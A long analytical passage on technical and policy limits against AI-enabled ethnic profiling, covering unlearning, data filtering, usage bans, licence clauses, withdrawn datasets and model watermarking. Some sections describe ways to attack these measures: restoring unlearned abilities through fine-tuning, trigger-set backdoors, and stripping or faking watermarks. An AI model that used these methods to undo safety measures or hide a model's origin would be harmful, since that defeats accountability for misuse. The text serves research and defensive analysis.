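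These tests cover age and gender in one collection, and none of the methods retrained the network. Retraining methods for CLIP exist, including one in *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) that removes the targeted knowledge and then repairs the damage, but its tests used objects and artistic styles. Retraining would not guarantee that the forgetting lasts. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that used 1% of the forgotten material and cut the effect of one method by more than 80%.

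Unlearning a demographic trait can also change features correlated with it. *UNO* made a generator of celebrity faces unlearn men, who had been about 29% of its output. Female faces with broader smiles replaced the male ones, and faces that were already female gained more eye make-up. Unlearning an ethnic label could likewise change the hairstyles, clothing or backgrounds associated with it.

Filtering has been less successful with pictures than with biology texts. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures and tested it mostly with prompts written to provoke unsafe output. When 9.6% of the training pictures were unsafe, 26.4% of the output was unsafe, and when none were, 16.6% still was. They suspect that the generator can combine harmless elements into something harmful. Fine-tuning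 the cleanest model on entirely safe pictures raised its unsafe output by 8.7 percentage points.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) examines child protection groups' recommendation to keep photographs of children out of the training data for image generators that also learn from adult sexual content. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the children, which would leave millions of pictures of children in a collection of billions. Even perfect filtering did not protect a model with public weights, because further training could restore what was missing. The filtered models were also worse at drawing playgrounds and less likely to produce a young woman when asked for a "woman".

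### Why ethnicity is a hard case

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for entire fields of science or engineering, and poorly for simple tendencies such as toxic language or for niche scientific topics. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, which a filter can remove, while a tendency can arise without precise knowledge. Sorting faces by ethnicity is not quite a tendency, but it is similarly hard to filter out because nearly every photograph of a face contains the information needed to learn it.

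Labels are easy to leave out of training data, but they are also easy to put back. Sony and colleagues trained their ethnicity classifiers on 4,000 photographs, which is much less work than assembling thousands of specialist scientific papers. A model that accepts several pictures at once might not even need training, since a user could show it a few labelled faces next to the new one, much as a user could give a filtered language model the abstract that contains the answer. Like task blocking, unlearning might delay a stranger who has few labelled faces, but it would hardly delay a government with identity records.

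Suppression during training may also be less effective for face models, because their makers cannot filter out the faces. Glarou and Jaggi found that suppression worked much better when combined with filtering. They suspect that without filtering, a large model could still learn the subject, because ordinary training keeps teaching what suppression tries to remove.

Unlearning may be more useful in a hosted model that customers cannot fine-tune, because outsiders cannot run even a few hundred steps of training on it. It would stop casual requests to name someone's ethnicity, but not the owner or a customer who has another model.

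Fairness testing would still be possible, but somewhat harder. Auditors usually use their own labelled data, such as FairFace, so they could check whether a model makes more mistakes on one group than on another. They would lose a convenient way to sort a large unlabelled collection and see which groups are missing. They would also have to check whether the unlearning itself made the model less accurate for particular groups. In the experiment by Haruna and colleagues, the method with the best average for the three remaining groups cut accuracy on young men by 14 points.

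Filtering training data would probably work better for a language than for faces. A developer can recognise most Uyghur text and leave it out, and a model never trained on Uyghur would be poor at monitoring people who write in it. But it would be just as poor at translating for Uyghurs or tutoring them, and the state laboratory at Minzu University is already collecting its own text.

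## Usage restrictions on hosted services, downloadable models and datasets

A usage restriction forbids certain uses of a model but leaves its abilities intact, unlike unlearning and filtering, which are meant to remove an ability. This affects ordinary users very little, since a face matcher sold under a rule against ethnic profiling matches faces as well as it did before. But the rule has an effect only if somebody notices a breach and can act on it, and the chances of that depend mostly on who holds the model or the data.

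### What the owner of a service can see

The owner of a hosted model can refuse customers, watch for misuse and end their access, but how much it can see varies. A chatbot company can read the conversations. A cloud company that rents out storage and computing power has usually promised not to look at its customers' data. A vendor whose software runs on a police force's own machines may not see how it is used.

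A hosted face matcher also gives its customers less information than a downloaded one. Microsoft's and Amazon's face services return similarity scores but not embeddings, so a customer can't train a small ethnicity classifier on the embeddings as Terhörst and colleagues did. A customer could still compare each new face with a few hundred labelled ones and guess its ethnicity from the closest matches, much as Osorio-Roig and colleagues did with protected templates. That would take hundreds of comparisons per face, and the provider would have a fair chance of noticing.

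### Face services from the large American companies

Microsoft turned some customers away before it had a detailed public policy. In April 2019 Reuters reported that the company had refused to put face recognition in the cars and body cameras of a California law enforcement agency, because the software would have led officers to stop too many innocent women and members of minorities. It had also declined to install the technology on cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House rated as not free. More accurate software would have resolved the company's stated objection in the California case, but not its objection to the citywide cameras.

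In June 2022 Microsoft withdrew the functions of its public face service that estimated a person's gender, age, emotional state, hair, facial hair and make-up. The change applied immediately to new customers and within a year to existing ones. Microsoft also began requiring anyone who wanted face matching to apply and describe the intended use. The service had not offered an ethnicity label, but some of the withdrawn functions, such as the one for facial hair, could have served as proxies for ethnicity.

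The other large American companies drew their lines in different places.

| Company | What it stopped | What it left available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Sales of face recognition to US police departments (2020); estimates of gender, age and emotion (2022) | Face detection for anyone; matching for approved customers |
| Amazon | Police use of face comparison in criminal investigations (2020, extended in 2021 until further notice) | Searches for missing people; matching for other customers |
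| Google | General-purpose face recognition in its cloud (a 2018 decision not to offer it) | Face grouping in Google Photos; recognition of celebrities for approved media customers |
| IBM | General-purpose face recognition and analysis software (2020) | Systems built for a particular customer |

IBM's withdrawal from the facial recognition market was the most directly relevant to ethnicity. The Intercept reported in 2018 that a 2017 version of IBM's video analysis software could tag people in body camera footage as "Asian", "Black" or "White". When IBM left the market in June 2020, its chief executive wrote to members of Congress that the company opposed the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance and racial profiling. In 2023, The Verge and Liberty Investigates found that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract to provide the UK Home Office with a biometrics platform for police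 and immigration officers that includes face matching. IBM replied that this was not a general-purpose product or mass surveillance. That reply is consistent with the wording of the 2020 letter, though a reader of the letter could reasonably have expected a broader commitment.

All of these limits are promises that a company can change by itself. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to pursue surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms. Its decision about cloud face recognition was separate, but Google could also change that by itself.

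Police forces could also still buy face-matching software from specialists such as Clearview AI or NEC, whose software runs Mobile Fortify. The large companies' restrictions made face matching less convenient to get. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union published records showing that a sheriff's office in Oregon paid Amazon less than $15 a month for face searches. A small police force that couldn't afford a specialist's system probably felt the loss of such a service, but a national ministry would not have.

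### Bans at OpenAI

OpenAI reviews some of what people type into ChatGPT for abuse and publishes some of its findings. Its *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes the case closest to ethnic persecution, in which a user probably connected to a Chinese government body asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would check transport bookings against police records, much as face recognition can check faces against a watchlist, and warn of travel by people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk, a category the user did not define.

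OpenAI banned the user, but the user had asked only for the text of a proposal, so the ban took away only help with writing. OpenAI could not confirm what technology the user had in mind or whether any part of the government had such a tool. It judged that the Chinese accounts in this group belonged to individuals and did not reflect large-scale adoption of ChatGPT by institutions. It called its findings a limited snapshot, and it cannot see what agencies do with models they run themselves.

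The company found these users itself, without a tip from the press. Between February 2024 and October 2025 it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the full report that contains the Uyghur case, explains that investigators look for patterns in an account's behavior over time rather than relying on single requests, because much of what such users ask for is ordinary, such as translating a text or changing some code. For example, somebody who wanted an ethnicity detector could ask a chatbot for code that trains a small classifier on a table of numbers, and the request would look like a student's homework unless the column headings revealed its purpose.

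OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool to monitor social media abroad. The tool was meant to find calls for protests about human rights in China and pass them to the Chinese authorities. The group also used ChatGPT to translate and analyse screenshots, some of them announcements of protests for Uyghur rights in Western cities. One operator used ChatGPT to debug the tool's code.

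That code referred most often to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and Ollama, a program that runs open models on the user's own machine. So the tool appeared to rely on OpenAI for part of its development and on a downloaded model to run. OpenAI saw no sign that the tool had run on OpenAI's models, and could not tell whether or where anyone had deployed it. It wrote that assessing the impact would require information from others, including the operators of open models. But the only operator of a downloaded copy may be the agency doing the monitoring.

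OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a later case, in which a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the refusal had delayed the campaign by two weeks at most. Investigators then found one of the report's hashtags spreading on several platforms, with almost no audience.

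In reports, the same user described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad. The user wrote that it had 300 staff in one province alone and used locally deployed models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI's evidence for this is mostly the user's own account, and officials writing to impress their superiors may exaggerate. But investigators found online activity that matched several of the claims, including a fake obituary for a living dissident.

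OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reports another group of accounts, probably from China and connecting through VPNs, which hide a user's location. The accounts wrote comments on American tariffs and asked for help designing social media monitoring systems. A ban gives the company a record of what these people are trying to build, though they can return under another name. The published version of that record has helped outsiders who would otherwise have to rely on tenders and manuals alone.

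### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Journalists, not Microsoft, uncovered the company's best-known case of misuse. From 2022, Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, used Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, to store intercepted phone calls between Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, according to an investigation by the Guardian and the Israeli magazine +972. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) summarises the findings. The unit had turned to Microsoft because it lacked the capacity to store a whole population's calls. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held some 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, and the system was reportedly designed to analyse millions of calls a day.

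Microsoft (2025) explained in May, after earlier criticism, that the Israeli defence ministry was bound by the same terms as any customer, which prohibit using Microsoft's cloud and AI services to inflict harm or to affect people in ways that the law forbids. The company believed at the time that it had kept its human rights commitments. The Guardian published its investigation on 6 August.

Microsoft opened a second review and on 25 September disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees from the company's president, Brad Smith, explains how it reached the decision. Reviewers read Microsoft's own financial statements, emails and internal documents, but not the ministry's data, because the company promises customers that it won't access their content in this kind of investigation. The records supported parts of the Guardian's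 account, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that some of the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not obtain under its own rules.

Microsoft's promise of privacy protects many people whom a government might want to persecute, including activists who keep membership lists in the cloud. It also means that Microsoft can prohibit mass surveillance but has no direct way to see violations. OpenAI is more willing to read users' content, and it found its Uyghur case without help. I would not conclude that cloud companies should start reading everything, because a company that reads customers' data can also hand over what it finds.

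The unit seems to have lost little. A Guardian report, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, cited sources saying that the unit moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Amazon and the Israeli military did not respond to the newspaper. Microsoft acted seven weeks after the first article. Berger quotes Israeli press reports in which unnamed military officials said that the unit had backed up its data and that the military's operations were not harmed. Those officials had reason to minimize the damage, but their account is consistent with this timing.

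In June 2026 Microsoft closed the inquiry. Covington & Burling, the law firm that ran it, confirmed the interim findings, but nobody examined the contents of the military data, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use*. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that the company would tighten its controls on work with national security agencies. The changes include stricter checks before Microsoft signs such contracts and a new review of how it oversees staff with security clearances, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026).

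A review before signing is probably the most useful of these measures, because the customer does not yet have anything to move. The general manager of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary also left, and Microsoft put its French subsidiary in charge of the Israeli one. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* calls these steps extremely meaningful but notes that journalism and the legal review that followed prompted them, rather than criticism from the company's own staff. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* describes regular consultation with vulnerable groups or their representatives, but this evidently did not bring the phone calls to light.

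Berger welcomes the cut-off because courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies, but worries that if cut-offs become common, agencies may avoid private companies, especially foreign ones. Their systems would be slower and more expensive at first, and nobody outside the agencies could switch them off.

### What licences for downloadable models forbid

The maker of a downloadable model can attach conditions to the download. The best-known licences that do this are the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), proposed in 2018 as a way of sharing models and code while forbidding particular uses. These conditions are called behavioural-use clauses, and makers have since written many versions. The table compares two common sets, which differ in ways that matter for preventing persecution, with the permissive MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which come from ordinary software.

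| Terms | Discrimination | Inferring personal traits | Policing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenRAIL-M, as used for the image generator Stable Diffusion | Forbids uses that aim to discriminate, or have that effect, on legally protected grounds | Forbids harming people because of known or predicted personal characteristics, but not prediction itself | Forbids producing information for law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes |
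| Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama | Forbids discrimination in jobs, credit, housing and essential services | Forbids inferring sensitive information, including demographic information, without a legal right to it | No general ban, though it forbids military use and espionage |
| MIT and Apache 2.0 | No clause | No clause | No clause |

Meta's clause on demographic information comes closest to naming ethnicity detection, but it allows whatever the law allows. Police in a country whose national standards list ethnicity among the attributes a camera system should detect could claim the right to infer it. The discrimination clause in OpenRAIL-M has a similar weakness, because it refers to legally protected characteristics. Its policing clause doesn't depend on local law in that way, and on a plain reading it would prohibit Maharashtra from using a model under that licence to look for suspected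 Bangladeshis.

A wider clause can also prohibit legitimate uses. One early RAIL licence forbade using the software to detect or infer a person's race, religion or skin colour at all. That would rule out a Uyghur detector but, read strictly, would also stop an auditor from sorting test photographs by race to check which groups a system fails.

Few of these terms apply to the models likely to be used to build a face recognition or classification system. InsightFace, the project behind the ArcFace matcher, releases its trained models for non-commercial research only. This restricts companies that want to sell them, but a state laboratory could plausibly call its work non-commercial research. FairFace, which has seven racial labels, is released under a Creative Commons licence that requires little more than attribution.

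Use of behavioural clauses grew quickly at first. In the 2024 paper *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues counted about 40,000 software and model repositories whose licences included such clauses at the end of 2023. They worried mainly that the many versions would confuse users, and argued for standard clauses that makers could adapt to fields like medicine.

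The count does not measure how influential each model is, and several of the most influential models released since then have licences without behavioural restrictions. DeepSeek's earlier models came with a list of forbidden uses, but in January 2025 the company released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT licence, which has none. Later that year OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, with a separate usage policy. Chinese police staff who run DeepSeek or Qwen on their own machines, as the user banned by OpenAI described, may not be bound by any behavioural clause.

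### How the clauses get lost

RAIL licences generally require anyone who shares the model, or builds something from it, to pass on the restrictions too. *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, a 2025 study by Jewitt, Li and colleagues, examined how often licence terms are passed on in this way. It compared the licences of 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, with those of 140,000 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 35.5% of the cases where a model went into an application, the application's licence replaced restrictive clauses with permissive terms.

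The loss needs no bad intent. Suppose a laboratory publishes a vision-language model under a licence that forbids police use. A programmer builds a photo-sorting program on top of it, and labels the whole project "MIT", perhaps because that is what the programmer always does. A camera company then finds the program, reads the label and sees no restrictions. The clause still binds on paper, but nobody further down the line has seen it. (The study's figure covers restrictive terms of all kinds, such as bans on commercial use, so it doesn't measure how often a clause about discrimination disappears.)

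*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, also 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found the same drift between models. As people fine-tuned one model to make the next, licences tended to become more permissive, often in breach of the original terms.

Software could fix some licence conflicts. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that encodes almost 200 licence clauses as rules and checks projects for conflicts, and they report that it can resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in applications. It would help companies that want to comply, but it would not stop someone from removing a clause on purpose.

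### Whether anyone can enforce them

In 2022 Contractor, McDuff and colleagues argued for behavioural-use licences because ethical guidelines are hard to enforce and a licence is a legal instrument. Peter Henderson, who also led the work on task blocking, and the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley doubt that such licences have much legal force. They make their case under American law in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, which first appeared in late 2024.

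1. A licence gives permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid. For software, the owner's power to forbid usually comes from copyright.
2. Copyright protects what a human author creates. An automatic process sets a model's weights, so they are probably not protected, and there may be nothing to license.
3. The maker could fall back on contract law. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and someone who gets a copy from a third party may never have agreed to anything.
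4. Even against a person who did agree, federal copyright law can override a contract claim under state law if the contract in effect recreates a copyright that Congress did not grant. Henderson and Lemley see recent court decisions moving in that direction.
5. Other statutes, such as those against computer intrusion, offer little help.

They add that users constantly break these terms, and that no model maker had yet sued for damages or an injunction over it. Companies had only suspended accounts. They think many such terms, especially those that forbid building competing models, stifle research and competition and should be unenforceable. For really dangerous uses, they would prefer legislation.

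Open-source licences once faced similar doubts about enforcement. In 2008 a US appeals court held in Jacobsen v. Katzer, a dispute over software for model railways, that the author could enforce the conditions of such a licence through copyright. That ruling may not extend to model weights, which are produced by training rather than written by a person. Contract is a stronger basis for enforcement. Meta has required people to accept its terms before it gives them the Llama weights, so it has a contract with every direct downloader, and courts outside the United States need not follow American rules on when federal law overrides state contract law. Licences can also have an effect without a court case. A company with a legal department will often avoid a model whose terms forbid its planned use, and a sharing site can take down a copy whose uploader has ignored the licence.

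These replies are strongest for a business that sells abroad and has something to lose, and weak for a police ministry. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence, although Meta's terms forbade military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised but could do little else. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats the episode as an allegation, but cites it as evidence that licence terms often can't be enforced, and concludes that the concern should be who can technically get the weights. An owner can also exempt a military from its terms, which then protect nobody from that military. Days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let American national security agencies and their contractors use Llama.

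Before a model's maker can enforce a licence, it also has to learn that somebody is using the model and show that their software is derived from it. Watermarks are meant to show the derivation, but the maker would probably never learn of a detector running on a private police server.

Access rules also lose force when users can easily switch to another model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports an estimate that open models lag the best closed ones by six months to a year. That delay would matter to someone who needs the newest abilities, but sorting posts by topic or faces by group doesn't require them. The tool in the Peer Review case, for example, used a model with 8 billion weights.

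### Withdrawn datasets

In 2016 Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about 10 million pictures of nearly 100,000 people, collected from the web for face recognition research. Its terms allowed only non-commercial research. In 2019 the Financial Times, drawing on work by the artist and researcher Adam Harvey, reported that the people pictured had not given consent and that companies citing the dataset in their papers included SenseTime and Megvii. Both companies named Uyghurs in patent applications that year. Microsoft took the dataset down without an announcement. It told the newspaper that the site had been for academic purposes and that the employee who ran it had left.

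In the same months Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, which contained video of more than 2,000 people walking across its campus in front of eight cameras. Researchers used it to train systems that follow a person from one camera to the next by clothing and build rather than face. Carlo Tomasi, the professor responsible, apologised to students and said the project had broken the terms of its ethics approval by filming outdoors and making the data available to anyone.

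*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cite these two datasets and a third, Labeled Faces in the Wild. Researchers went on using both withdrawn datasets. Copies stayed on file-sharing sites, but much of the later use was of derivatives that other groups had made by cleaning, cropping or relabelling the originals. Microsoft's deletion did not remove these because Microsoft did not host them. Models already trained on the pictures also stayed in circulation. The datasets' terms worked no better than the clauses in software, since it was often unclear whether a restriction to non-commercial research also covered a derivative or a model trained on one.

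One derivative, MS1MV3, is a cleaned version with about 5 million pictures of 93,000 people, and it is still a standard training set for face recognition. In 2026, seven years after Microsoft withdrew the original dataset, Öztürk and colleagues tried to remove ethnic information from an ArcFace network trained on MS1MV3. They were trying to protect people, and most others who use the dataset mean no harm either. Laboratories have an incentive to keep using it, because giving it up would mean retraining their networks and losing direct comparison with earlier work.

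Peng and colleagues conclude that no single act by a dataset's creator can prevent harmful uses. They want creators to monitor a dataset for as long as people use it, and to write licences that say clearly what applies to derivatives and trained models. They also want conferences and the researchers who use the data to share the responsibility. Some of this work takes little effort. For example, a notice on the old page explaining why the data was removed would have reached people who otherwise found only a dead link and a working copy somewhere else.

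Withdrawing a dataset might prevent more misuse when the data are rare than when they are easy to replace, as photographs of celebrities are. If a university held the only large collection of labelled Uyghur and Han faces, removing it within a week could keep it from people with few resources. Removing it after three years, with hundreds of copies in circulation, would achieve almost nothing. Removal at either time would make no difference to a government with its own identity photographs.

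### Retracted papers

Journals can also retract published studies. In the largest case so far, reported by the Guardian in February 2024, the Wiley journal *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracted 18 papers by researchers in China. Many of the papers studied DNA from minorities, and several of the researchers had links to public security authorities. One paper used blood samples from 120 Tibetans in Lhasa. Yves Moreau, who has also criticised the sale of DNA kits to Chinese police, had raised concerns in 2021. The review took over two years and found inconsistencies between the research and the consent documents.

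Journals have been slower to act on facial recognition studies. In 2019, four researchers asked Wiley to retract a 2018 study that had trained algorithms to distinguish Uyghur faces from Korean and Tibetan ones, using photographs of students at a university in Dalian. Nature reported in November 2020 that Wiley had not retracted it. Wiley said the article was about a particular technology and did not endorse its use.

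Journals retracted the DNA papers because of how the researchers had treated the people in their studies. Editors know how to judge that, but under the usual rules they would have little reason to object to a method for picking out Uyghurs if the team's consent forms were flawless. Consent also means less when the person asking for a blood sample works with the police, just as it meant less for the refugee who felt unable to refuse because he needed the Smart Card.

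A retracted paper stays online with a notice on it, and its method still works. Retraction does not affect the databases that police have already filled. It penalizes researchers whose careers depend on publications, and it may make foreign universities warier of joint projects, but it does not penalize a police laboratory that does not need to publish.

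## Watermarks and fingerprints

A company that builds an ethnicity detector on somebody else's model can deny where the model came from. To enforce its licence, the maker of the original model needs evidence that the detector was built on it. That evidence can come from a watermark, which the maker hides in the model in advance, or a fingerprint, which is an existing quirk of the model that the maker records. Neither stops anyone from using the model.

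Watermarks on generated pictures and text, by contrast, show that a particular picture or passage came from an AI system. They don't help with an ethnicity detector, because it outputs a label or a score, which has almost no room for a hidden mark. Casper and colleagues also point out that some text watermarks depend on the program that runs the model, so anyone with the weights can switch them off.

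### A trigger-set watermark

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), Adi, Baum and colleagues taught image classifiers to give odd answers to a secret set of pictures, called the trigger set.

1. The maker collects 100 abstract images that fit none of the classifier's categories.
2. The maker draws a label at random for each image. One abstract image, for example, got the label "automobile".
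3. The maker seals the images and labels in a cryptographic commitment, a record that reveals nothing about its contents and that nobody can alter afterwards, and publishes it with a date.
4. During training, the maker adds two trigger images to every batch of ordinary ones, so that the model learns the odd labels along with its real job.
5. Later, somebody shows the trigger images to a suspect model and counts how many answers match the secret labels.
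6. The maker opens the commitment for a judge, who can see that the images and labels existed before the dispute.

With ten categories, the marked model matched all 100 labels and an unmarked model matched 7. With 100 categories, an unmarked model matched 1. Ordinary accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

Attackers use the same technique to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. In a face recognition system that unlocks doors, a secret picture designed to produce a wrong answer would be a security risk if it leaked.

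Testing also reveals the trigger images to the suspect, which can then train its model to answer them differently. Adi and colleagues suggest relying on a trustworthy judge, or embedding several trigger sets and revealing one at a time, though embedding too many reduces the model's accuracy.

### How many matches are enough

Suppose the maker has 20 trigger images and the classifier has ten labels. An unrelated model matches each secret label with a probability of one in ten, so it should match about two. The probability that it matches eight or more is

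P(X ≥ 8) = Σ C(20, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 8 to 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 20. The first term, for exactly eight matches, is 125,970 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9¹², or about 0.00036. The remaining terms bring the total to about 0.0004, so chance alone gives this result about 4 times in 10,000.

This holds even if the suspect model uses some of its ten labels more often than others. A model that called every abstract image a bird would still match only a tenth of the secret labels on average, because the maker drew them at random. The calculation fails if the maker chose the labels another way. *ComMark* (2025), which was tested on face recognition among other tasks, gives all its secret pictures the same label. An unmarked model that favoured that label could match many of the secret labels, so the maker has to set the threshold by trying the pictures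 on unmarked models.

The strength of a match as evidence also depends on how many models are tested. A match with a 4 in 10,000 chance of happening by accident is strong evidence against one product that somebody already had reason to suspect. But if the maker ran the test on all 1.86 million models in the Hugging Face study of licences, nearly 800 unrelated models would match by accident.

A detector that outputs only "Uyghur" or "non-Uyghur" is harder to test. An unrelated model would match about 10 of 20 labels by chance, with an 87% chance of matching at least eight. The maker would need 18 matches for evidence as strong as in the first example.

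### Marks in the weights, and fingerprints

A maker can also put the mark in the model's weights, by training the model until a secret calculation on some of them produces a chosen message. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) reports that such a mark survived up to 100 further passes through the training data in every test. Reading the mark requires the model file, whereas checking a trigger set requires only the suspect model's answers.

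Fingerprints need no change to the model, so its maker can still create one after release. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the maker trains several copies of its own model and several unrelated ones. The maker then searches for slightly altered pictures that the copies misclassify in the same way as the original, but the unrelated models do not.

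Another kind of fingerprint checks whether the suspect model responds differently to the maker's training pictures than to other pictures, as a model trained on them tends to do. This is a poor test for face recognition because many laboratories train on the same public collections, such as the MS1MV3 version of Microsoft's withdrawn dataset. The test could therefore link networks whose makers never shared a model.

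According to Casper and colleagues, researchers can also reconstruct family trees of models from the weights alone. Existing methods mostly deal with models fine-tuned from a single parent, and cannot yet handle a model made by merging several others.

### Marks in embeddings

Trigger sets suit classifiers with a fixed list of labels. A face matcher has no such list, and people who adapt a model to a new task usually replace its output layer. Adi and colleagues acknowledged that a new set of labels "will probably break" their test. When they put the original output layer back, three adapted models still matched 72%, 62% and 24% of the secret labels. Even 24% was strong evidence, because that model had originally sorted pictures into 1,000 categories and its unmarked counterpart matched none. But the tester needs the suspect model's weights to swap the layer.

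A mark in the embeddings avoids the problem of labels. In *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026) hide a 64-bit message in the embeddings of a fixed set of ordinary pictures. Each bit has its own secret calculation. If embeddings had only two numbers, the calculation could be the first number squared minus the second number squared. The embedding (0.80, 0.60) would give 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, and a positive result stands for a one. The embedding (0.60, 0.80) would give −0.28, which stands for a zero. The real test averages each calculation's result over all the pictures, and the maker trains the network until the 64 averages have the right signs.

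An unrelated network should get about 32 bits right, and Karim and colleagues count 46 or more as a detection. None of the ten unmarked networks they tested reached that threshold. They point out that testing ten networks can only show that the false alarm rate is below about 26%, so they rely on a statistical argument.

The tests used small pictures of objects rather than faces, and marking lowered the classifier's accuracy by 1.3 points. Networks trained to copy the marked embeddings lost 4.4 points on a test that labels each picture by its nearest neighbours. If marking degrades the original model's embeddings in a similar way, a marked face matcher would be less accurate at comparing people.

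### What survives modification

Early watermarking schemes held up poorly against attacks. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, tested eleven schemes that claimed to resist removal, and each failed against at least one attack. No single attack defeated all eleven, but combinations of attacks did, and the models stayed accurate.

Recent watermarks better survive ordinary changes to a model. *DeepTracer* (2025) reports a mark that disappeared only after 90% to 100% of the weights were deleted, which left the model useless. In *ActiveMark*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2025) hid 32-bit messages in CLIP, a general image model, and then fine-tuned it to outline objects in pictures. On 98% of the test pictures, the recovered message had at most four wrong bits. Random guessing would do that well on about one picture in 100,000. The test feeds the message into a middle layer and reads it from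 the embeddings, so the tester again needs the network itself.

The table shows what happened when Karim and colleagues altered ten marked networks in ways that somebody with a stolen copy might.

| Change to the marked network | Accuracy afterwards | Networks in which the mark was still detectable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.4% | 10 of 10 |
| Storing each weight in only four bits | 51.0% | 10 of 10 |
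| Deleting half the weights | 57.6% | 10 of 10 |
| Fine-tuning for ten passes through the data | 57.2% | 10 of 10 |
| One simple change to the exported embeddings | 61.4% | 0 of 10 |

The mark survived damage to the weights that lowered accuracy by up to ten points, but a change that didn't lower accuracy hid it completely. The last row is the relevant one for a state laboratory, which can afford to hire an engineer who has read the paper.

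Someone who can only query a model can copy it by distillation, training a new network to imitate its outputs. The copy contains none of the original weights, so a mark in the weights is lost. Karim and colleagues found that a copy carries a mark only if the mark is in the output it imitates. When the new network imitated the embeddings, the mark in the embeddings appeared in all ten copies, but a separate mark in the class scores appeared in none. When it imitated the class scores, the results were reversed. An older watermark designed to survive distillation was detectable in nine of ten originals but in none of the copies.

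Most of these figures come from researchers testing their own designs, as did the results that made several unlearning methods look strong. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study marks for models released under licences that restrict use. In *SEW*, they acknowledge that no existing scheme stops every attack. They found that a model often responds to inputs that merely resemble the secret ones, which helps an attacker find and remove the mark. Training the model to ignore these similar inputs protected the mark against six known attacks.

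### False claims

A dishonest accuser can also produce a match with a model that isn't a copy. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the accuser trained a small model on public photographs of celebrities and made 100 slightly altered pictures that fooled it. Such pictures often fool other models too. The accuser can seal them in a dated commitment and wait, so the date doesn't prove who copied whom.

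Liu and colleagues tried this on Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that detects features of faces and was not derived from their model. It gave the expected odd answers 68.4% of the time, well above the 42.4% that counts as proof of copying under the trigger-set method. A simple calculation of chance would also have suggested copying, because with two possible labels an unrelated model matches 68 or more out of 100 only about 2 times in 10,000. But that calculation assumes random labels, and here the accuser had made the pictures to fit the labels. Producing them took about nine minutes of computing once the accuser's models were ready. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports that existing fingerprinting methods are also open to false claims, and proposes a fingerprint designed to resist them.

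The best remedy is for the judge to generate the trigger set, though makers would then have to involve a judge before releasing each model. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the judge could train several unrelated models and discard any evidence that also matches those. These checks matter a great deal when the accusation is that a company's model is inside a police system for finding Uyghurs, because an innocent supplier could lose its customers or be investigated over a false match.

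### Testing a police or military system

A trigger test requires someone to feed chosen pictures into the system and see its answers. A maker who learns about the system from a newspaper can do neither. The system's face detector would also probably not pass abstract images on to the classifier, so the maker would need trigger images that look like faces.

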